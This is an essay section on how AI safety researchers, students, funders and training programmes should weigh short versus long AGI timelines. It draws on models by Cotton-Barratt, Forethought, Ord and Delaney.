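If AGI arrives in three years, few people will have worked on alignment, so each of them will have done a larger share of the work. Their work may also be more relevant. Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that it is easier to predict how developers will build AGI if they do it soon. In that case, researchers today can study systems that may closely resemble the dangerous ones.

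A short window is probably also riskier, because there is less time to prepare and takeoff is likely to be faster. Suppose the short window has a 25% chance and carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, while the long one has a 75% chance and carries a 10% risk. The short window then accounts for 57% of the total risk (10 percentage points out of 17.5), even though it is a third as likely. But higher risk makes extra work more valuable only if that work can reduce the risk. Someone who thinks a three-year window is almost hopeless may do better to prepare for a longer one.

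Planning for too short a window is also the easier mistake to correct. People who plan for three years can make a new plan if AGI is still far off in 2030, while those who plan for twenty may find out too late that they were wrong. Delaney notes an exception for work such as building a community, which takes many years and cannot be rushed at the end.

### Cotton-Barratt's argument for unlikely early scenarios

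Cotton-Barratt (2015) gave the most careful version of the argument about numbers in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He compared work aimed at AI arriving within twenty years with work aimed at the fifty years after that. He said almost everyone at the time agreed that AI was much more likely to arrive in the later period. He argued that the early scenarios might still deserve more effort, because many people would have a chance to deal with a late risk, but only people already around could deal with an early one.

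His model starts from ignorance about how hard the problem is. If it might take 1,000 researcher-years, 100,000 or anything in between, each doubling of the total work raises the chance of success by roughly the same amount. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 then helps as much as going from 50,000 to 100,000. The value of one extra researcher-year is therefore proportional to 1 ÷ r, where r is all the work anyone does before the deadline, including past work. This gives:

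value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (p_soon ÷ p_later) × (n_soon ÷ n_later) × (r_later ÷ r_soon)

Here p is the probability of each scenario and n is how relevant today's work will be when people need it. Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked, for rough estimates. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, extra work on the early scenarios was about three times as valuable as extra work on the later ones, even though the early scenarios were less than a quarter as likely.

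This first model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much others do later. His second model assumes the opposite, that anyone who raises the total work done so far by 1% keeps it 1% higher from then on. The date of AGI then stops mattering, and the formula becomes:

value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (p_soon ÷ p_later) × (h_later ÷ h_soon)

where h is the work people have already done on each problem. The medians were 0.22 and 3, which gives 0.66, so work on the later scenarios was about one and a half times as valuable.

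Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models, but warned that switching from one colleague's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion. The first model gives a ratio of 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every input and 153 with the highest. He therefore concluded only that the two kinds of work were of broadly similar value, that the models weakly favoured more work on early scenarios, and that an unusually good opportunity in either was often better than a typical one in the other.

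The same formula can compare a three-year window with a twenty-year one. The table uses the earlier totals for a field of 600 people and adds 3,000 researcher-years for past work. It assumes that these two windows are the only possible ones and that today's work would be equally relevant in both. The last column shows how likely the short window must be for work aimed at it to be as valuable as work aimed at the long one.

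| Growth of the field | Total work, three-year window | Total work, twenty-year window | Break-even chance of the short window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,800 | 15,000 | 24% |
| 21% a year, slowing towards 10,000 people | 5,400 | 71,000 | 7% |
| 21% a year throughout | 5,400 | 142,000 | 4% |

In the second model, the break-even chance is 50%, because the field has the same history whichever window turns out to be correct. A person's choice of window therefore depends heavily on whether their work brings in more work later. Recruiting and teaching are closer to the second model, while running experiments is closer to the first, so someone who runs experiments should favour the short window even if it is fairly unlikely.

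These thresholds don't apply if alignment includes serial work that takes longer than the short window.

### Forethought's case against assuming the short window

In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, January 2026), Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill challenge the usual preference for planning for short timelines. They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

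In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely builds transformative AI. Governments have barely adopted AI, no binding international agreement exists, and progress after automation is fast. People working on AI safety have plenty of money but too little time to spend most of it well. In the 2035 scenario, the leader is probably still American, though perhaps a different company or a government project, and society has had about a decade to get used to AI. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Takeoff is probably slower, so people may be able to use a great deal of human-level AI labour during it.

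Longer windows leave time for money, people and knowledge to grow. Forethought suggests that resources might continue to grow at 10–25% a year, the historical range for effective altruism. At those rates, resources would be 2.6 to 9.3 times as large after ten years and 6.7 to 87 times as large after twenty.

That range rests on little evidence. A footnote in the forum version of Forethought's *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* cites Todd's estimate that the number of people in effective altruism grew by 10–20% a year between 2015 and 2020. The footnote also gives a growth rate of 24% for committed money, excluding the FTX fortune, but the sums it lists, $10 billion in 2015 and $29.5 billion in 2021, imply about 20% a year.

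Growth also helps an individual funder less if everyone else grows too. If a funder's money grows by 10% a year in a field that grows by 21%, its share of the field shrinks by about 60% in ten years. Forethought also acknowledges that governments and other donors will probably do more about AI risk if they have longer to notice it. That would leave fewer good opportunities for the people who started early.

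### What the future is worth if alignment succeeds

Forethought's more unusual argument is about what happens after people avoid an AI takeover:

value of reducing takeover risk = reduction in risk × value of the future without a takeover

Preventing a takeover achieves less if a small group then seizes power, or if a war or an engineered pandemic follows. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chance of avoiding four such failures over roughly the next century: extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes, leaders with bad values, and a breakdown in how people develop their values or reconcile them with other people's. They multiplied the four chances to get a value for the future on each date, on a scale where 1 is certain success.

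| Automation of AI research by | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| End of 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| End of 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The future is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one on Taylor's figures, and 54% more on MacAskill's. Ignoring how likely each date is, someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore focus on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

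Early dates score worse mainly because a few people might take control. If the United States gains a dominant lead, Taylor puts the risk of a coup there at 22% in the 2027 scenario and 10% in the 2035 one. Late dates also score worse, mainly because authoritarian governments have more influence. Taylor puts the chance of China gaining a dominant lead at 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2045, and she thinks extreme concentration of power would follow in about half of those cases.

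The estimates favour the middle date, 2035, and give little reason to plan for the long window over the short one. MacAskill's values for 2027 and 2045 are almost identical, and Taylor's is higher for 2027. Her estimate is also slightly inconsistent, because her four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. Correcting this would reduce the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75%.

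Taylor and MacAskill put little trust in their numbers. They call the work a rough research note, describe several inputs as guesses they cannot explain, and consider their simplifying assumptions too strong. They initially expected the future to be more valuable on longer timelines, but then found this far from obvious. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the short timeline first. They still maintain that planners should consider how much the future would be worth, as well as how much they can reduce the risk.

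A difference of 29% or 54% is also small compared with the other uncertainties. In Cotton-Barratt's survey, the ratio of total work alone ranged from 1.4 to 30. The difference could decide a close case but not outweigh a large gap in the number of people available, or whether they have time to finish.

Forethought concludes that people trying to prevent a takeover have the most leverage if automated AI research is two to ten years away. Researchers who already know the field and can start immediately should lean towards the shorter end of that range, because a shortage of skilled people is likely to be the main limit. Funders should lean towards the longer end, because useful projects could hardly absorb tens of billions of dollars in two years, and because funders could spend far more once they can pay for AI workers that are safe to use. For work on other problems, such as preventing coups,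 Forethought favours scenarios more than ten years away, when people are more likely to have avoided a takeover.

Delaney weighs similar reasons and finds those for planning for a short window a bit stronger. He suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which AI has a 30% chance of arriving. That would be early 2029 on Kokotajlo's forecast from March and around 2033 on Ord's. This is a rule of thumb, but it fits the asymmetry in correcting mistakes better than planning for the median does.

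### Ord's case for a portfolio

In an essay on broad timelines that Forethought published in March, Ord argues that people should prepare for the whole range of dates. Governments cannot wait for the uncertainty to clear, because it will probably last until AI is already transforming the world. They also cannot choose whichever credible date they prefer. He compares a government that does this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

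He recommends hedging, which means giving early scenarios more attention than their probability alone would justify. He thinks the wider world does too little of this, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early date.

Some of the most valuable projects take years to pay off. In 2009, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Someone who insisted on results within three years might not have started either project.

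Ord uses his example of a five-year book project to show how the risk of finishing too late reduces a project's expected value. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving before the book is finished, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains their best option about half the time after they allow for AI.

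That 80% assumes success would be equally valuable whenever AI arrives. If success is worth four times as much in the early scenarios, they account for half of the author's expected impact (0.2 × 4 = 0.8, the same as 0.8 × 1). A five-year project then has to be twice as good to match one that pays off immediately. Ord notes that extra work is worth more while few people are doing it, and that this sometimes matters more than the chance of being too late.

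In the LessWrong discussion of Forethought's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of it but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. He gave full automation of AI research a 50% chance within five years, so he discounted slow projects much more heavily than Ord did. He also thought that people find it easier to think practically about a near deadline, and that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AGI comes later, whereas the reverse is less often true.

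Greenblatt is probably right about the people and skills that such work produces, since a researcher who spends three years testing current models will still know how to run experiments in 2030. But the methods may not last. Ord points out that there were no large language models nine years ago, and the next nine years could bring changes as large. Ord and Cotton-Barratt also worried that if people expect AI soon and it does not come, the public may stop listening to warnings about it.

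In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Forethought's essay, another reader disputed Ord's claim that people who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly against AGI arriving early. The reader thought people were doing too much alignment research and too little to delay AI, and that nearly all research on other AI problems assumed there would be time to finish it. Ord himself was unsure, and it is hard to say who is right because nobody has measured how effort is divided among different possible dates.

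It makes sense for a whole field to prepare for a range of AGI dates, even if each person in it should specialise. If each doubling of work brings the same gain, the field does best when the total work that would precede each date is proportional to that date's probability. Later recruits will do most of the work in a long window, so people who are useful today should mostly plan for a short one, and people who would be useful only later should plan for longer ones. Delaney similarly would have people at AI companies and in key government posts concentrate on very short timelines, and school pupils on longer ones, even if they all have the same forecast.

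### Choices for four kinds of planner

One reader of Delaney suggested a table of actions and dates to show which actions are valuable no matter when AGI arrives. The next table does this for a student, an experienced scientist from another field, a funder and a training programme. The entries are judgements based on the evidence so far.

| | Pays off within three years | Pays off only over a longer window | Useful in both |
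|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Joining an existing project within months | A doctorate followed by leading a research group | Engineering skills and supervised research |
| Senior scientist | Testing alignment methods on current models | Founding a new field, or a decade of theory | Supervising people who are already trained |
| Funder | Jobs for trained fellows and managers for them | Student outreach and a safety field in China | Long grants to groups that can start now |
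| Training programme | Short conversion courses for experienced people | Teaching beginners and preparing future mentors | Teaching people to judge research |

**A student** should first find out how soon they could be useful. By the entry dates given earlier, someone who needs two years of training is too late for a three-year window, so only the long window matters to their choice. In a 20-year window, allowing a year for adoption, a two-year route would leave 17 useful years and a five-year doctorate would leave 14. The doctorate is therefore worthwhile if it makes each useful year at least 21% more valuable.

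The choice is harder for a student who could contribute after six months. Suppose the window has a 30% chance of being short, a year of work is equally valuable in either window, and the student produces nothing useful during the doctorate. To be worthwhile, the doctorate then has to make each later year of work 37% more valuable. If a year of work is worth ten times as much in the short window as in the long one, that rises to 78%.

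*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* argues that a doctorate usually trains people to lead research much better than the alternatives do, though it is not the best preparation for most jobs in the field. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* gives more weight to whether a doctorate suits the person. It notes that if AGI comes soon, it will probably come from something like today's leading models, which are harder to work on at a university. It also warns against starting a doctorate before checking whether one is necessary. Applying for research jobs and doctorates in the same year would be an easy way to check.

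*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* offers a more formal method. For each of 2027, 2032 and 2042, the student writes down how likely AGI is in that year, the plan they would follow if they were certain of that date, and how much good the plan would then do. They multiply each plan's benefit by the probability of its date and follow the plan with the highest result.

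This method ignores what each plan would achieve if a different window turned out to be the real one. Suppose the short window has a 30% chance and the long one 70%. Starting work now would achieve 3 units of good in the short window and 4 in the long one, while a doctorate would achieve 0 and 5. If we count only the window each plan is meant for, starting now scores 0.9 (30% of 3) and the doctorate scores 3.5 (70% of 5). Counting both windows raises the score for starting now to 3.7 and leaves the doctorate at 3.5, so the student should start now.

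**A senior scientist** who can become useful within months has the strongest reason to act as if the window is short. Waiting three years would use up all of the short window but only about a sixth of the useful years in the long one. Forethought gives detailed plans for applying existing techniques as an example of work that is most valuable if AGI is near. A scientist can also supervise some of the trained people who cannot find a place, which helps whether the window is short or long.

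The exception is someone suited to slow theoretical work. If Soares is right that some alignment work takes decades, a few people have to start it now and ignore the possibility of a short window. They would need an employer or funder who accepts that their work might be worthless if AGI arrives in three years.

A funder has more reason than a researcher to think about the 2030s, but that doesn't justify holding back money from work that is ready to start. Outreach to university students and building a safety field in China take years to produce results, so a funder who expects AGI in 2035 or later should already be supporting them. Funding jobs for people who have finished training is more urgent. In the earlier spending models, it was also better to spend faster as AGI got closer.

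Long grants to groups that can start at once are a good choice whether AGI is a few years or two decades away. If a funder promises a team five years of salaries and AGI arrives after three, the money for the last two years would probably have done little good elsewhere. If AGI takes twenty years, the team will have had the security to attempt slow research. The main drawback is that the funder can't move promised money to something better.

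Forethought says that shares in the leading AI companies are a better investment if AGI comes soon, because over a longer period the companies might lose their lead or their valuations might crash. But money is also hardest to spend well when the window is short. A funder holding such shares should agree on posts, managers and computing power in advance, so that it can spend quickly if the shares rise.

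A training programme can change its plans more easily than a student halfway through a doctorate. MATS, for example, can reconsider every few months whom to admit. As long as a three-year window remains plausible, programmes should give most places to people who are nearly ready to do alignment research, especially experienced engineers and scientists who could soon supervise others.

The programme should still keep some places for beginners. On the invented figures used earlier, a future mentor who enters now contributes almost nine times as much over twenty years as one who enters ten years later. If the window is short, reserving a tenth of the places would reduce the programme's output by at most about a tenth. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because employers already cannot hire all the fellows who finish.
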